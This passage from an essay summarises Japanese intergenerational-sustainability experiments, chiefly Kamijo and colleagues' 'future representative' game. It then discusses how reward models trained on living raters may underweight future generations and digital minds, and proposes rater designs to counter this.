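If they are right, it matters a great deal when a system first extrapolates people's volitions. People alive in a century might protect digital minds much better than people alive today would. But waiting would only help minds that don't exist until then.

### Giving later generations a speaker

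Some researchers in Japan have tried to increase people's concern for later generations instead of only measuring it. Saijo (2019), in *Future Design*, recalls suggesting that some living people form a "Ministry of the Future" and negotiate with everyone else. He learned in reply that the Iroquois already considered decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come. The proposal eventually led to a trial in the township of Yahaba.

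Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea in a game with real money. They divided 180 Japanese students into 12 chains, each with five groups of three that played one after another. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and decide how to share the payment. For the first group in a chain, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Each time a group chose A, the payments available to every later group in the chain fell by 900 yen. If all five groups chose B, each got 2,700 yen, for a total of 13,500. If they all chose A, they got 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, for a total of 9,000.

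In seven of the chains, one member of each group had the job of negotiating for later groups. This representative still took a share of the present group's money, so arguing for later groups could cost them some of it. Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option B in 21 of 35 cases (60 per cent), compared with 7 of 25 (28 per cent) for groups without one.

The payoffs roughly show how little weight the present groups gave to later ones. Participants saw a diagram with five groups after the first. By choosing A, the first group gained 900 yen and took 900 yen from each of those five, if the later groups' choices stayed the same. A group that gave each later group a quarter of the weight it gave itself should therefore have chosen B. Four of the five first groups without a speaker chose A.

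The speakers also seem to have influenced the other members. Just before the group decided, 54 per cent of the other members favoured B, compared with 28 per cent of participants in groups without a speaker. Groups without a speaker were all unanimous by then, 18 for A and seven for B. Groups with a speaker disagreed more often and talked for almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half. Even among the speakers, 10 of the 33 whose final opinion was clear favoured A.

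A speaker made the most difference in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial". Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify prosocial participants, who prefer outcomes that are good for everyone or equal. In groups with at least one member who was not prosocial, none of the nine without a speaker chose B, while 13 of the 21 with a speaker did. When all three members were prosocial, 7 of 16 groups without a speaker and 8 of 14 with one chose B, which is no clear difference. A speaker may therefore partly make up for missing concern, which a target based on living people would need to do.

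The evidence is weaker than 60 groups might suggest, because each group could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Comparing whole chains avoids this problem. The chains without speakers had 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 sustainable choices, and those with speakers had 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. If speakers made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 5 per cent of the ways of dividing the 12 chains into sets of five and seven.

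Kamijo and colleagues point out other limits. Students may have acted as they thought their professors wanted, particularly in Japan, where social norms are strong. Participants could also see members of the later groups in the waiting room, and nobody had to imagine a delay of decades. In Bangladesh, rural groups have chosen the sustainable option more often than urban ones, so results from one population may not apply to another.

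The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem for a system that influences who will exist. The later groups were already in the building, their number did not depend on anyone's choice, and they all wanted money. A speaker for people in 2226 would have to guess what those people will want, and which people the speaker represented would depend on the policy chosen. A speaker for digital minds would also have to decide whether to argue for creating them at all. The experiment shows that representation can change how living people treat those who are certain to come, but it did not test whether representation would work for those who might never exist.

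The speaker also gives later people only a voice in the discussion. The three present members still make the decision, so in the terms used for AI targets, later groups count indirectly. The speaker changes how much the people with standing care about later groups, or at least how much they act as if they do.

Later studies used other methods, so they do not directly replicate the result with speakers. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), each player decides alone in 36 situations, choosing either a larger payment that imposes an irreversible cost on later players or a smaller one that does not. Before deciding, players take the position of the next generation. As the title indicates, this made them more likely to protect later players. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*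 (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) tested this "future ahead and back" method in field experiments with groups of three in competitive societies. *Accountability as a resolution for intergenerational sustainability dilemma* (Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues, 2019) tested a way of making each generation accountable to those that follow.

### What a model can learn from living raters

The raters whose choices train a chatbot's reward model are all living people. The interests of later generations, animals and future digital minds therefore affect this training only to the extent that raters notice them and prefer answers that take them into account.

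Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two nuclear waste stores to build. One answer recommends the cheap store and explains the savings clearly. The other recommends the sound store because the cheap one will leak in 200 years. A rater who cares about clear writing may choose the first answer without holding any view about later generations. The reward model treats this choice the same as one by a rater who considered the leak and decided it did not matter.

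Asking raters directly about populations would give clearer evidence, but the surveys show how this could go wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the larger hell, with 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −90, to a hell with only the 1,000 at −100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger hell gets a score about 0.41 higher. If the reward model learns from many such choices to favour a higher average, it will also favourably score adding a million people at −90 to the original 1,000. That raises the average to about −90.01 but increases total suffering from 100,000 units to 90.1 million.

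If the developer had asked the same raters for a general principle, they would probably have said that creating such people is bad. So how the model evaluates a population could depend on whether it was trained on specific cases or stated principles. Training on many practical cases, as Anima International suggests for animal welfare, may work less well in population ethics, where specific cases produced the more obvious mistakes. A developer could look for raters whose answers to cases conflict with their principles and ask them to reconsider before using either in training.

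Developers could also borrow from the Japanese experiments by asking some raters to judge on behalf of people who will live later. The students persuaded one another in discussion, which raters working alone cannot do, so the one-person method that Shahen and colleagues tested might fit better. A rater would first say what someone living near the waste store in year 200 would want, and then compare the answers as usual. If this changed many of the choices, the developer would learn that its way of collecting ratings had partly caused the model's apparent indifference to later generations.
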